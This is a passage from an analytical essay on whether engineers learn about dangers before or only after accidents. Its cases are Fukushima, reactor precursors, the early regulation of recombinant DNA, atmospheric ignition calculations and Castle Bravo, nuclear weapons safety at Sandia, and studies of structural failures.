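Prior knowledge of the danger at Fukushima came from prediction, because nobody had seen a large wave reach the plant. In 2002 a Japanese government panel on earthquakes concluded that a major tsunami earthquake could strike anywhere along the Japan Trench, including the stretch off Fukushima, where none had been recorded. In 2008 engineers working for the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) applied this conclusion to the Fukushima Daiichi plant. They took a model of the fault that caused the Sanriku tsunami of 1896, moved it south, and calculated that water could reach about 15.7 metres above sea level. Four of the six reactors stood on ground 10 metres above sea level, and the company's official estimate of the water height was then below 6 metres.

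TEPCO's managers doubted that such an earthquake could happen there. They asked the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the question and built no defences in the meantime. The company gave the regulator the 15.7-metre figure on 7 March 2011. Four days later a magnitude 9 earthquake sent a tsunami over the site, with water reaching roughly 15 metres in places. It flooded the emergency generators and switchgear of the older reactors, and three cores melted.

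The estimated height was almost exactly right, but partly by coincidence. The calculation assumed an earthquake of about magnitude 8, and the real one released roughly thirty times as much energy over a much longer stretch of fault. The waves also struck the site from a different side. In 2022 Japan's Supreme Court relied on such differences in ruling that the government was not liable, reasoning that a seawall built to the estimate would probably not have kept the water out. One judge dissented because watertight doors and walls around the equipment could have prevented the accident.

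The dissent is more persuasive about what engineers knew. They could see that deep water on the site would disable the electrical equipment, and that a reactor without power cannot cool its fuel for long, even if they had not predicted the right earthquake. Flooding had already damaged safety equipment at the Blayais plant in France during a storm in 1999. Further down the Japanese coast, the operator of the Tokai No. 2 plant had raised the wall around its seawater pumps after the local prefecture issued a new tsunami estimate in 2007. In 2011 the tsunami flooded one section, where workers had not finished sealing the openings. Tokai lost one of its three emergency generators, but the other two supplied enough power to keep the reactor cool.

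The tsunami changed the regulation of known hazards. Japan replaced its nuclear regulator in 2012 and gave the new one power to apply new safety standards to existing plants. Operators added higher walls, watertight doors and mobile generators.

### Thousands of scenarios and a few precursors

A sceptic can reply that describing an accident in advance is unimpressive, because analysts who write down thousands of accident paths will nearly always find the one that happened on their list. If a list has 5,000 paths and a company can afford to guard against only 50, a path's presence on the list gives the company no reason to choose it over the others.

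The Advisory Committee raised a related difficulty when Congressman Morris Udall asked how likely the Davis-Besse event would have seemed beforehand. It warned that such a probability is "ill-defined" because it depends on which other events the analyst groups with the one that happened. The committee's own papers include two estimates for the event that differ by a factor of about 25. The commission's staff counted any loss of the main water supply followed by a stuck relief valve, and got 3 in 100 per reactor-year. The committee's fellows counted only cases in which the crew also cut the injection and then closed the valve in time, and got about 1 in 800.

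This objection is fair against WASH-1400, which on its own gave the operators of Three Mile Island no particular reason to worry about one valve. It is much weaker against Davis-Besse and Ignalina. In both cases, one of the thousands of possible paths had appeared at a real reactor, and the engineers who examined it could say what would make it dangerous. The remedies were easy to work out from these warnings. A single page of instructions would have been enough at Three Mile Island, and a strictly enforced limit on raising rods would have greatly reduced the danger at Chernobyl.

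Fukushima is the hardest case for the view that theory can reveal dangers before an accident does. The 15.7-metre figure came from a calculation, and other models that TEPCO tried gave lower waves, so a manager in 2008 could reasonably ask why he should trust it over the others. But disagreement about the height was a poor reason to do nothing for three years. The flood at Blayais had already shown that water could disable a plant's safety equipment, and the cheaper precautions would have helped against a range of waves.

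These three cases don't show how often a warning as strong as Dunn's turned out to be mistaken, because the record still lacks a count of false alarms. Engineers at other plants reported stuck valves and odd readings that led to nothing. Even so, acting on Dunn's warning would have taken very little effort.

### The four questions

| | Three Mile Island | Chernobyl | Fukushima |
|---|---|---|---|
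| Had anyone named the hazard? | Yes, in WASH-1400 and after Davis-Besse | Yes, at Ignalina in 1983 | Yes, in the 2008 estimate, though its likelihood was in dispute |
| Did anyone understand the mechanism? | Yes, by early 1978 | In its parts, but not how they would combine | Yes for the flooding, but not for the size of the earthquake |
| Did anyone know a remedy? | Yes, keep the injection running | Yes, limit the raising of rods and redesign them | Yes, protect or raise the electrical equipment |
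| What made people adopt it? | The accident | The accident | The accident |

These answers count more heavily against Petroski's strong claim than the Comet and Aloha 737 accidents do. The aircraft investigators had to correct a false belief about how metal would behave, whereas the reactor investigators mostly found beliefs that were already correct but that somebody had failed to pass on, enforce or take seriously.

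These cases support only part of Häfele's argument. He was right that engineers could describe reactor accidents in advance, and that they would disagree about events nobody had seen. But he wrote as if only a disaster could be a real experiment. The stuck valve at 9 per cent power and the rod test before start-up also served as experiments on real reactors, and they hurt nobody. Engineers could have learned from them by ordinary trial and error.

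He hoped that the licensing debate would replace trial and error, but that debate depends on such results reaching it. Dunn's warning stayed inside Babcock & Wilcox. The Soviet designers told the plants about the Ignalina result, but no independent regulator could force them to change the rods. TEPCO kept its calculation from the regulator for almost three years.

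## Recombinant DNA, where precautions came before any accident

The biologists who first planned to join DNA from different species, making what is called recombinant DNA, had only a suspicion of danger, whereas engineers had warnings from incidents, measurements or calculations at real plants before Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, proposed putting DNA from SV40, a virus that can cause tumours in animals, into a bacterium common in the human gut. Some of his colleagues worried that the altered bacteria might infect a laboratory worker, cause tumours and spread to other people. Berg cancelled the experiment. Morone and Woodhouse (1986) tell this history in *Averting Catastrophe* as one of five case studies of how the United States regulated risky technologies.

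In June 1973 participants at a research conference asked the National Academy of Sciences to examine the risks. Berg organised the academy's committee, which published a letter on 26 July 1974 asking scientists to voluntarily put off two kinds of experiment. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes both. In one, scientists would give bacteria a resistance gene that their species did not already have. In the other, they would attach genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria copy and can pass to one another. Scientists observed the pause. The committee also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government agency that funds much American medical research, to write safety guidelines, and it called for an international meeting.

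The meeting took place at Asilomar, California, on 24–27 February 1975 (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). The participants decided to continue the pause on the most dangerous experiments and allow the rest under safety rules. According to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, their two main principles were that scientists should plan containment as part of every experiment and that its strength should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. *Exploring the Impact of Tensions in Stakeholder Norms* notes that nobody could estimate the risks well in 1975, so the participants expected the first estimates to be intuitive and to improve with knowledge.

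In a remark quoted in *Trust in Science*, Philippe Kourilsky, who attended, asked how anyone could find out how real the danger was without doing experiments, which themselves carried some risk. Containment addressed this problem by letting scientists do the experiments in conditions where a mistake would probably harm nobody outside the laboratory.

### Physical and biological containment

The NIH guidelines, issued in June 1976, sorted experiments by possible hazard and required stricter containment for the more hazardous ones. To keep organisms inside the building, the NIH required the most hazardous experiments it allowed to be done in a sealed laboratory with air locks, equipment to decontaminate the air, steam sterilisers and shower rooms.

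Biological containment relies on the organism itself. For the more dangerous experiments, scientists had to put the new DNA into bacteria that tests on animals and people had shown were too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Even the least hazardous experiments required an approved host, usually K-12, a laboratory strain of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*.

Physical and biological containment back each other up, and they fail for different reasons. A worker who props open an air lock breaches the physical barrier, but the weakened bacteria are still unlikely to survive outside the laboratory.

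The NIH also banned six classes of experiment, though it could make exceptions if scientists showed that they had taken enough precautions:

- growing more than ten litres of altered bacteria
- deliberately releasing altered organisms into the environment
- using DNA from certain disease-causing organisms
- using genes for toxins that harm vertebrates
- creating certain plant diseases
- giving drug resistance to organisms that cause disease

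Morone and Woodhouse think containment made the regulators' task much easier than it was for large reactors. The NIH could assume that bacteria would sometimes get out and ask what the escaped bacteria would do, without having to list every way a flask might break or a worker might make a mistake.

Many people outside the laboratories were unconvinced. In the summer of 1976 the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, led opposition to a planned Harvard laboratory, and in 1977 members of Congress proposed sixteen bills to regulate the research, none of which reached a floor vote. By then scientists were reporting results that suggested the original fears were exaggerated.

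### Testing the fears one at a time

To cause an epidemic, the bacteria would have to escape and establish themselves in people or elsewhere in nature, or pass their new DNA to organisms that could. The new DNA would also have to make its host dangerous. Scientists could test these steps separately.

They thought the most likely escape route was a worker accidentally swallowing some bacteria. In at least four sets of studies, volunteers swallowed K-12, as many as ten billion bacteria at a time. The bacteria died within days, and none came out alive. Over two years, other researchers tested stool samples from 64 people who worked with K-12 using only ordinary precautions, and never found the strain. By the 3/n rule, this shows with 95 per cent confidence only that fewer than about one in twenty such workers would carry it. The volunteer studies were a more severe test, because the volunteers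 swallowed far more bacteria than anyone would be likely to swallow by mistake.

Experts on infectious disease reviewed this evidence at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977. Their chairman wrote to the NIH that K-12 did not appear to establish itself in the human gut. He was more cautious in his summary in the published proceedings, where he noted that antibiotics, starvation, diet, low stomach acid and drugs that slow the gut can all affect whether bacteria settle there, and wanted more experiments on these factors. The NIH added rules on laboratory practice to cover some of these cases, though Morone and Woodhouse doubt that anyone could enforce them.

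The chance of an infected worker starting an epidemic also looked small. In a study of almost 4,000 infections caught in laboratories, only two involved any type of *E. coli*, and neither patient infected anyone else.

The hardest question was whether scientists could create a dangerous organism by accident. To find out, the NIH's advisory committee recommended trying to make one deliberately. Researchers chose polyoma, a virus that infects mice and can cause tumours in rodents, and put its DNA into *E. coli*. If bacteria could cause disease by carrying viral DNA into an animal, mice given these bacteria should catch polyoma.

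To interpret the result, the researchers needed to know how infectious polyoma DNA was without bacteria. Israel, Chan and colleagues (1979), in *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters*, found that injected DNA was 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient than the complete virus at infecting mice. Injecting between a ten-thousandth and a thousandth of a microgram could still infect a mouse, but mice that ate microgram amounts, at least a thousand times as much, did not become infected. This suggested that if a worker swallowed altered bacteria, any viral DNA released into the gut as the bacteria died would be unlikely to cause an infection.

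The researchers then gave mice the altered bacteria in thirteen experimental combinations. Only one caused infection, and much less often than the virus itself. In a related series, hamsters developed no tumours under normal experimental conditions, but did when the bacteria carried two copies of the viral DNA, which could happen by accident.

Most scientists found these results reassuring, but a few critics pointed out that the infected mice had caught a virus by a route that did not exist before. Both readings are fair, because the altered bacteria were safer than polyoma virus but more dangerous than the same bacteria without viral DNA. The comparison with the virus is more useful for deciding how much containment to require, since biologists already knew how to handle viruses safely.

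Other evidence also suggested that the risk was low. Analysts calculated that insulin from escaped bacteria would have little effect on the body, even if bacteria carrying the insulin gene replaced all the normal *E. coli* in someone's gut and produced as much insulin as they could. Biologists also learned that bacteria cannot normally use plant or animal genes unless someone alters the genes first, which made a dangerous accident less likely. Twenty-seven scientists, most of them virus specialists, met at Ascot in England in 1978 and concluded that viral DNA inside K-12 was no more dangerous than the virus it came from, and usually less so.

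### Relaxing the rules

In 1978 the NIH reduced biological containment for K-12 experiments to the lowest level. In 1981 it exempted most of them from the guidelines, and by the spring of 1982 it no longer banned any class of experiment.

The NIH also relaxed the rules for most experiments that did not use K-12, although the evidence for doing so was weaker. The feeding studies and thirty years of work with K-12 showed that one feeble strain could not live in people, but they were little evidence about hardier strains. Safe results apply only to cases that resemble the test in the relevant ways, as Boeing found when its well-glued test fuselage lasted longer than the Aloha aircraft.

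Some critics suspected that scientists had agreed so quickly because outside regulation threatened their work and, increasingly, their business interests. The NIH both paid for the research and regulated it, so scientists who wanted grants had a reason not to annoy it. Morone and Woodhouse accept that self-interest probably played some part, but they note that the Atomic Energy Commission had the same two roles and nuclear experts still disagreed in public. They think biologists agreed because their fears could be tested, whereas most predictions about a severe reactor accident could not. This explains the agreement about K-12 well, but it does not rule out that self-interest hurried the agreement about other organisms. Morone and Woodhouse concede that the NIH could have tested more thoroughly and loosened the rules more slowly.

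### Wildavsky's case against trial without error

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought precautions of this kind could easily go too far. Days after the accident at Three Mile Island, he wrote a letter to *American Scientist* defending an earlier article, "No Risk Is the Highest Risk of All". In *Trial Without Error*, Wildavsky (1979) objected to the rule that nobody may try a technology without a guarantee that it will do no harm.

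His main argument is that people make things safer by finding and correcting mistakes. The first models of a machine are rarely reliable, but their users discover the faults and the builders of later models remove them. If nobody tries the first models, the faults stay hidden. A ban on risky trials therefore also prevents the learning that would have reduced the risk.

He also argued that only large organisations can afford to prove that something will never do harm, because the proof requires ruling out one imagined danger after another. Small competitors drop out and society comes to depend on fewer methods, so a danger that nobody imagined does more damage when it occurs. Money spent guarding against imagined dangers also can't be spent on recovering from real ones.

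Wildavsky wrote that the steam engine would never have survived such a test. He was probably right, and the world would have lost a great deal without steam power. But steamboat owners could have kept their engines and still paid for tests like the Franklin Institute's before so many boilers exploded.

Wildavsky did not want people to rely on trial and error alone. He said the choice was how to balance anticipation, which means preventing harm in advance, with resilience, the ability to recover from unexpected harm. In his letter he suggested guarding against only the most likely or most dangerous evils and dealing with the rest as they came. The year before, in *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) had written that if the slightest error could spread into a catastrophe, people would need to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover.

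Wildavsky set a stricter condition in his 1988 book *Searching for Safety*. Short (1990), in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, reports that Wildavsky now preferred anticipation only when people can predict what will happen and know what to do about it. His 1978 and 1988 conditions give opposite advice about recombinant DNA in 1974. Biologists could not predict what the altered bacteria would do, so by the 1988 condition they should have gone ahead and dealt with problems later. But they feared an epidemic, which might have been impossible to reverse, so by the 1978 condition they were right to stop. The 1978 condition is better for a case like this, because ignorance is a poor reason to skip precautions when the worst outcome cannot be undone.

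Short also objects that Wildavsky adds up benefits and harms but pays little attention to who suffers the harm. People are unlikely to accept being injured by someone else's experiment just because society gains on average. Short also thinks Wildavsky relies too much on experience. If engineers predict dangers badly because they lack good theory, they may gain more from basic science than from further trials.

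### Making errors survivable

Morone and Woodhouse agree with Wildavsky that people cannot foresee everything and have to learn from mistakes. But they deny that the only options are to allow a dangerous trial or ban it.

Morone and Woodhouse observe that ordinary trial and error works well when mistakes are mild enough to bear and people get clear information about them reasonably soon. The first condition fails for a possible epidemic. The second failed for the pesticide DDT, because persuasive evidence of harm took about twenty-five years to accumulate. In such cases, they recommend changing the conditions so that trial and error becomes safe enough to use.

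They describe three steps:

1. Protect against the worst outcome first, and be cautious about it.
2. Reduce the most important uncertainties by testing, and watch for mishaps.
3. Tighten the precautions if the danger proves worse than expected, and loosen them if it proves milder.

The NIH came closer to this than any other regulator in their five cases. It began with bans and containment, and scientists then tested the most alarming possibilities in the host that most laboratories used. Each reassuring result allowed the NIH to permit more experiments, and biologists learned more from them. A permanent ban would have stopped that learning, as Wildavsky feared, while biologists would have learned sooner from unrestricted research but with a risk that nobody could then estimate.

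The approach does not determine how cautious regulators should be. Every extra precaution has some drawback, and Morone and Woodhouse admit that science alone cannot settle how safe is safe enough. The harm done by the pause is also hard to measure, because a medicine that arrives two years late is as hard to find in the record as an accident that was prevented.

A more serious limitation is that the first step depends on containment or something nearly as good. Morone and Woodhouse acknowledge that recombinant DNA was the easiest of their cases because scientists could both contain the danger and test for it. Scientists could do neither with the Earth's atmosphere, and once reactors grew large, no one could guarantee that containment buildings would hold. The strategy is therefore a good answer to Wildavsky for dangers that people can confine while they study them. For other dangers, it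 describes what regulators need but not how to get it.

### A hazard that never appeared

By the mid-1980s scientists had done thousands of recombinant DNA experiments without any known harm to health. We cannot tell from the strict early years whether containment prevented an epidemic or none would have occurred anyway. But after 1981 most experiments with E. coli K-12 continued without special containment and still caused no known harm. Together with the tests, this suggests that the K-12 experiments had been safe all along.

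The case is therefore good evidence that a field can learn about a danger without suffering a disaster, which counts against Petroski's strong claim. It is not evidence that theory can find a real danger in advance, because the biologists' experiments found that their theoretical fears were mostly unfounded for the usual host. The case is also an example of a false alarm. Such examples are missing from the history of reactor accidents, where only the warnings that came true are easy to find.

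Another case in *Averting Catastrophe* is better evidence for theory. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that fluorocarbons, the gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would release chlorine high in the atmosphere and destroy ozone, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. Scientists confirmed several steps of the theory with balloon samples and laboratory experiments, and in 1978 the US government banned most uses of these gases in spray cans. The government had no direct evidence of harm, because ozone varies so much naturally that most scientists doubted they could detect a loss smaller than about 5 per cent. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, which later research traced to chlorine from these gases. Chemists had found the danger by theory, although they had not predicted so sharp a loss there.

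The four questions need a small change for recombinant DNA, because there was no accident. Biologists had named a possible hazard by 1971, before anyone had done a recombinant DNA experiment. They had a plausible mechanism, but most of its steps failed when they tested them in *E. coli* K-12. They knew a remedy, because microbiologists already contained dangerous organisms, although many of the first recombinant DNA researchers were biochemists with less experience of containment. Some of the evidence did come from earlier accidents, including the thousands of laboratory infections that showed how rarely *E. coli* spread. Biologists adopted containment at first because colleagues they respected asked them to, and after June 1976 because the NIH, which funded much of their work, required it.

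## Nuclear weapons, where an accidental explosion could not be allowed

The physicists who built the first atomic bomb feared most that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They could not test this on a small scale first, whereas biologists could test altered bacteria in mice before deciding how dangerous recombinant DNA was. If a bomb heated the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse, and the fusion heated the neighbouring air, the reaction might spread around the world. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reports that Arthur Compton, a leader of the American bomb project, called this "the ultimate catastrophe" and thought it better to accept Nazi rule than to risk it.

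Before they tested the bomb in July 1945, physicists convinced themselves by calculation that it would not set the atmosphere on fire. Even so, when the chemist James Conant saw the flash, he briefly thought it had. Edward Teller and two colleagues wrote up the argument in August 1946 in Los Alamos report LA-602.

### LA-602 and Castle Bravo

Teller and his colleagues compared the energy that fusing nitrogen would release with the energy that hot air would lose as radiation. If the losses are larger at every temperature, the reaction dies out. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger, assuming in their most pessimistic version that two nuclei reacted whenever they collided. Experimenters had measured one roughly comparable reaction, between neutrons and nitrogen, and it was at most about a sixteenth as likely as the physicists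 had assumed nitrogen fusion to be. They also checked for reactions they might have missed, such as hydrogen reacting with nitrogen in steam above a heated ocean.

The calculated losses were larger at every temperature. At the highest temperatures the margin shrank to less than a factor of three, but no bomb then under consideration could heat enough air that much. The physicists concluded that the reaction was unlikely to spread. They still recommended further work, because their argument was complicated and had little experimental support. No nuclear explosion since has set off a spreading reaction.

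Weapons physicists made a worse forecast eight years later. On 1 March 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini in the Pacific. The designers had predicted a yield of 6 to 7 megatons, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, or 5 to 6, according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*. (A megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT.) The bomb yielded 15 megatons because the designers had wrongly assumed that one ingredient of the fuel would not react. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

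In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord compares the two calculations and observes that the physicists got one right and one wrong. He thinks this record was too poor to justify risking humanity's future, though he does not infer that the atmosphere had a 50 per cent chance of igniting.

The Castle Bravo calculation was harder to get right than the one in LA-602. The Castle Bravo designers had to predict a specific yield, so leaving out a reaction made their answer wrong. Teller and his colleagues only had to show that energy losses exceeded gains, and they could choose assumptions pessimistic enough to cover an omission. People have better reason to trust theory on a first trial if it predicts safety even under exaggerated assumptions than if it gives only a best estimate. But Castle Bravo yielded about two and a half times the forecast, and an error that large would have used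 up most or all of the margin in LA-602 at the highest temperatures. The conclusion of LA-602 therefore depended on its assumptions being pessimistic enough, which no experiment on fusing nitrogen had confirmed.

The Castle Bravo designers could find their mistake and correct it in later bombs, but if the physicists had been wrong that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, nobody would have survived to revise the theory.

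### Goldsboro and a loose nut

The armed forces wanted weapons that would always explode when the president ordered it and never otherwise. Such weapons had to be safe the first time, as *The History of System Safety* notes, but in practice engineers learned from many accidents and near misses, none of which produced a nuclear explosion. Stevens (2001), who worked at Sandia for three decades, describes several of them in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*. Sandia is the American government laboratory that engineers the non-nuclear parts of the weapons.

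In January 1961, a B-52 bomber's wing failed over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two nuclear bombs fell as the aircraft broke up. One landed by parachute with little damage. The other broke apart on impact, and part of it sank into waterlogged farmland. The Air Force dug down 50 feet but could not recover it. Five of the eight crew members survived.

Sandia's engineers had already designed a modification that would have made the bombs safer in such a crash, and the kits for it were on their way to the Air Force. After the accident, the Air Force took all bombs of this type out of service until it had modified them. Stevens knew of no procedure for checking that safety modifications reached the weapons promptly. The Goldsboro accident therefore revealed less about the bombs than about how slowly safety changes were adopted.

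The engineers learned more from a near miss in 1962. Crews unloaded four bombs from an aircraft at an overseas base and found a safety switch in each one set to armed. Paul Souder of Sandia spent seven months tracing the cause to a loose nut, which had made a stray electrical connection inside the aircraft. The Defense Department did not count the event as an accident, so it did not have to send a response team. Stevens, who supported the investigation, thinks it gave the designers essential information.

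Engineers also found a weakness in a nuclear bomb because of a mishap with a non-nuclear missile, without needing a nuclear weapons accident to reveal it. The Navy reported that the missile's rocket motors had fired on the deck of an aircraft carrier. Sandia established that radio and radar transmissions could set off some weapon components too early, and its engineers searched the whole nuclear stockpile for this weakness. They found it in one type of bomb, which the military kept in storage until the engineers had redesigned it.

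By 1963 Sandia's engineers had reviewed 14 such events in one report. They attributed six to design errors, three to random circuit failures, two to mistakes in procedure and two to accidents, and could not explain the remaining one.

### Palomares and Thule

Engineers paid less attention to what a crash or fire might do to a weapon. In December 1964 a bomber carrying nuclear weapons slid off an icy runway in Indiana and burned, but Stevens recalls no particular concern at Sandia about how weapons behaved in such accidents. He thinks designers did not fully appreciate the danger until about 1967, partly because nobody at the laboratory was responsible for raising safety concerns about weapon designs.

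In January 1966 a B-52 collided with a refuelling aircraft over Palomares in Spain. The ordinary chemical explosive in two of the B-52's four bombs went off when they hit the ground and scattered plutonium. Workers shipped about 1,400 tons of contaminated soil and vegetation to the United States, and searchers took until April to recover a bomb from the sea. On 21 January 1968 another B-52 crashed and burned on the sea ice near Thule in Greenland. The chemical explosive in its four bombs also went off, and the clean-up took four months.

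Scientists already knew that an accident could spread plutonium. In field tests in Nevada in 1963, British and American teams had measured how far it travelled. But Sandia did not publish a method for estimating the contamination until about six years later, a delay Stevens finds somewhat embarrassing.

The accidents had more effect on policy. After Palomares, the Air Force cut back the flights that kept nuclear-armed bombers in the air, reportedly because the flights had become expensive and missiles were replacing them. After Thule, it ended the flights. An Air Force committee under Teller, the physicist from LA-602, also recommended considering an extra safety feature for the bombs.

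Tom Brumleve, an engineer at Sandia's Livermore branch, was already asking for reform. In a memo titled "Let's Get Serious About Nuclear Safety", he pointed out that far more staff assessed whether weapons would work than whether they were safe. Managers worried that the memo would damage Sandia's influence, so they recalled it and kept a single copy on file, but it still started a debate. In late February 1968, about a month after Thule, a Sandia vice-president called a management review of nuclear safety, which Stevens believes was the laboratory's first. Later that year Sandia created a department to look for safer designs.

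### One in a billion

In 1967, before the Thule accident, Sandia's engineers began discussing new numerical limits with Carl Walske, a senior Defense Department official. Requirements at the time typically allowed a one in a million chance of a premature nuclear explosion, but did not specify whether this was per weapon or per accident. Sandia had meant per accident. If the limit were per weapon, a stockpile of 10,000 weapons would have had about a 1 in 100 chance of an accidental explosion, which no politician would have accepted.

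In a letter of 14 March 1968 Walske set separate limits for the period before launch:

- In normal storage and operation, the chance of a premature nuclear explosion must not exceed one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime.
- In abnormal conditions such as a crash or fire, it must not exceed one in a million per accident.

For 10,000 weapons, the limit for normal conditions allows a 1 in 100,000 chance of an accidental explosion over their lifetimes. The United States had about 30,000 weapons, which raises the chance to about 1 in 33,000.

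No test could confirm such figures. By the 3/n rule, engineers would need about three million crashes without a nuclear explosion to be 95 per cent confident of meeting the one-in-a-million limit for accidents. Multiplying estimated probabilities together was not a reliable substitute. In the late 1960s engineers learned that the chance of a nuclear explosion in one unusual kind of accident was about 1 in 1,000, when most people had understood the requirement to be one in a million. They reasoned that this kind of accident had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, so the overall chance was still one in a million. Stevens objects that such calculations do not properly account for the errors in each estimate. If the chance of such an accident were really 1 in 50, the overall chance would be 1 in 50,000, which is twenty times the limit.

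Stevens distrusted the tiny probabilities that military contractors calculated, and his department looked for a different way to meet the limits. Designers isolate the critical parts of a weapon from stray energy and require a deliberate signal so distinctive that a crash, fire or lightning strike is extremely unlikely to produce it. If an accident is severe enough to destroy that protection, another part the weapon needs should already have failed, much as the fuse in a hair dryer melts before the casing catches fire. Engineers can then argue that the weapon is safe based largely on how its materials behave, which they can test without a nuclear explosion.

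Parts of this principle predated the accidents at Palomares and Thule. In a 1961 joint statement, the weapons laboratories recommended isolating critical components from sources of energy and designing weapons so that a failure would leave them safe.

Walske expected his limits to add nothing to the cost or time of developing weapons, but they proved harder to adopt. When the first bomb with the new safety equipment went on alert in Europe, the older aircraft that carried it could not send the required signal in flight. So the Air Force chose to bypass that safeguard on the ground, which switched off one of the bombs' two protections against accidental explosion. In December 1990 an expert panel told the U.S. Congress that recent concerns about several weapons had forced the government to take immediate steps against accidents that might scatter plutonium or even cause a nuclear explosion.

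### What the near misses taught

Engineers had identified the hazards of accidental explosion and plutonium contamination before the accidents at Palomares and Thule. They understood some of the mechanisms, but they needed mishaps such as the one involving the loose nut to learn how an aircraft's wiring could defeat a safeguard. By 1961 they had general remedies on paper and a finished kit for the type of bomb at Goldsboro.

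Near misses led engineers to redesign particular weapons. The crashes helped end the airborne alert flights and made others more willing to listen to Sandia's safety engineers, while Walske's numerical limits came from concern about an ambiguous requirement. This history therefore gives little support to Petroski's strong claim. Engineers learned much of what they needed from events that killed nobody, and the accidental nuclear explosion they most wanted to prevent has never happened.

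### Skill or luck

Perrow classed nuclear weapons among the complex, tightly coupled systems in which he expected normal accidents. Yet Leveson, Dulac and colleagues point out in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009) that no nuclear weapon had exploded by accident in more than sixty years.

The political scientists Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini offered a more optimistic theory in 1991. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control, power grids and firefighting teams, which had few accidents despite dangerous work. Researchers in this tradition call these high-reliability organisations and attribute their record to technical expertise, stable procedures, a high priority on safety and a constant search for small errors. *High reliability organizations* (2019) describes the practical aim as finding and correcting the organisational faults that make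 accidents more likely. If the theory applies to nuclear weapons, the people who handle them have prevented an accidental explosion by doing their jobs well.

The Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan tested that idea on American nuclear forces in his book *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and found close calls that outsiders had not known about. In a conference abstract, also titled *Limits of safety*, he gives three reasons to expect more close calls. Extra safety devices can share a hidden weakness, one failure can quickly cause others, and people with narrow interests to protect learn poorly from accidents. Some of his cases come from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the danger was accidental war rather than a bomb going off by itself. He argues that individual good sense, the caution of Soviet pilots and luck did more to avert war than planned safeguards did.

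Sagan did not think the military was incompetent. Milan's *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* reproduces his conclusion that it had "less success than we knew" but more than anyone should reasonably have expected. Leveson and colleagues observe that readers can take the near misses he describes as proof of either luck or strong defences.

A careful count of near misses could show how much a record without accidental explosions owes to luck, which the record alone cannot. Suppose a weapon has four independent safeguards, each of which fails one time in ten. Of 1,000 mishaps, about 100 will get past one safeguard, 10 past two and 1 past three, and the chance of no explosion is about 90 per cent. If investigators instead found that 10 mishaps had got past three safeguards, this would suggest that the safeguards were failing together more often than they should. Even if the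 last safeguard still failed only one time in ten, the chance that it would stop all 10 is about 35 per cent. The organisation could have a perfect record in either case, but in the second the record would owe much more to luck.

Investigators would also need to know what kept each mishap from ending in an explosion. The outcome is evidence of skill if it came from a safeguard designed for that purpose, and of luck if it depended on the weather or where a bomb happened to land. An organisation that learns well should also rarely see the same fault twice, and it should apply fixes to its weapons quickly.

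The evidence in Stevens's history is mixed. At Palomares and Thule, the chemical explosive in six bombs went off without causing a nuclear explosion. A requirement in force by 1963 was meant to ensure this. The outcome is evidence of skilled design, but a safeguard that failed one time in ten would still work all six times about half the time. The search for the loose nut is what high-reliability researchers would predict, but it depended on a few determined engineers because official rules did not treat the event as an accident. The undelivered kits at Goldsboro and the recalled memo fit Sagan's account better. Stevens put more detail into a classified version of his history, so outsiders cannot make a full count.

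Leveson and colleagues think both theories neglect engineering design. Perrow assumed that people make complex systems safer mainly by adding backups, which also make them more complex. Designers can instead remove a hazard or loosen the coupling. Air traffic control is safe partly because it was designed to keep aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake in time. This explanation also fits nuclear weapons. A weapon designed to become inert in a fire is safer even if nobody responds well, and ending the airborne alert removed the most obvious way for a bomb to fall from the air by accident.

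Sagan recommends a similar change in *On the Brink* (2013), a review of Eric Schlosser's book about nuclear accidents. He argues that no American policy goal requires keeping more than a thousand weapons ready for immediate launch. Keeping fewer weapons on alert would reduce the risk whether the past safety record was due to skill or luck.

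## What studies of many accidents show

Researchers have counted accidents in construction, mining, aviation, railways and spaceflight, though outsiders cannot fully count mishaps with nuclear weapons. Historians tend to choose famous or instructive accidents, and counting avoids that bias. But somebody still has to decide what caused each accident and which category it belongs in.

### How many structural failures were new

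In 1976 the engineers Matousek and Schneider published a study of about 800 structural failures from the files of insurance companies. They concluded that effective checking could have prevented many of them. Hauser's *Lessons From European Failures* (1979) reviews an investigation of about 800 failures, almost certainly the same study. It reports that few structures failed in use and traces many failures to errors in planning or construction.

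A checker can catch only the mistakes he knows how to recognise, so if checking could have prevented many of these failures, engineers already knew enough to prevent them. But insurers' files probably consist mostly of ordinary buildings, whose designers rarely go beyond established practice. Petroski drew his thesis largely from record-breaking bridges, where new behaviour is more likely. New dangers could be rare among ordinary buildings and still common among the longest bridges.

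A later analysis covered 32 structural failures, selected for their technical detail and interesting lessons. None was a new type of failure, and contemporary structural theory could explain every cause. This shows that engineers neglected existing knowledge only if the theory was available when they made their decisions. Engineers today can explain why the Tacoma Narrows Bridge twisted apart, but its designers could not have done so in 1940.

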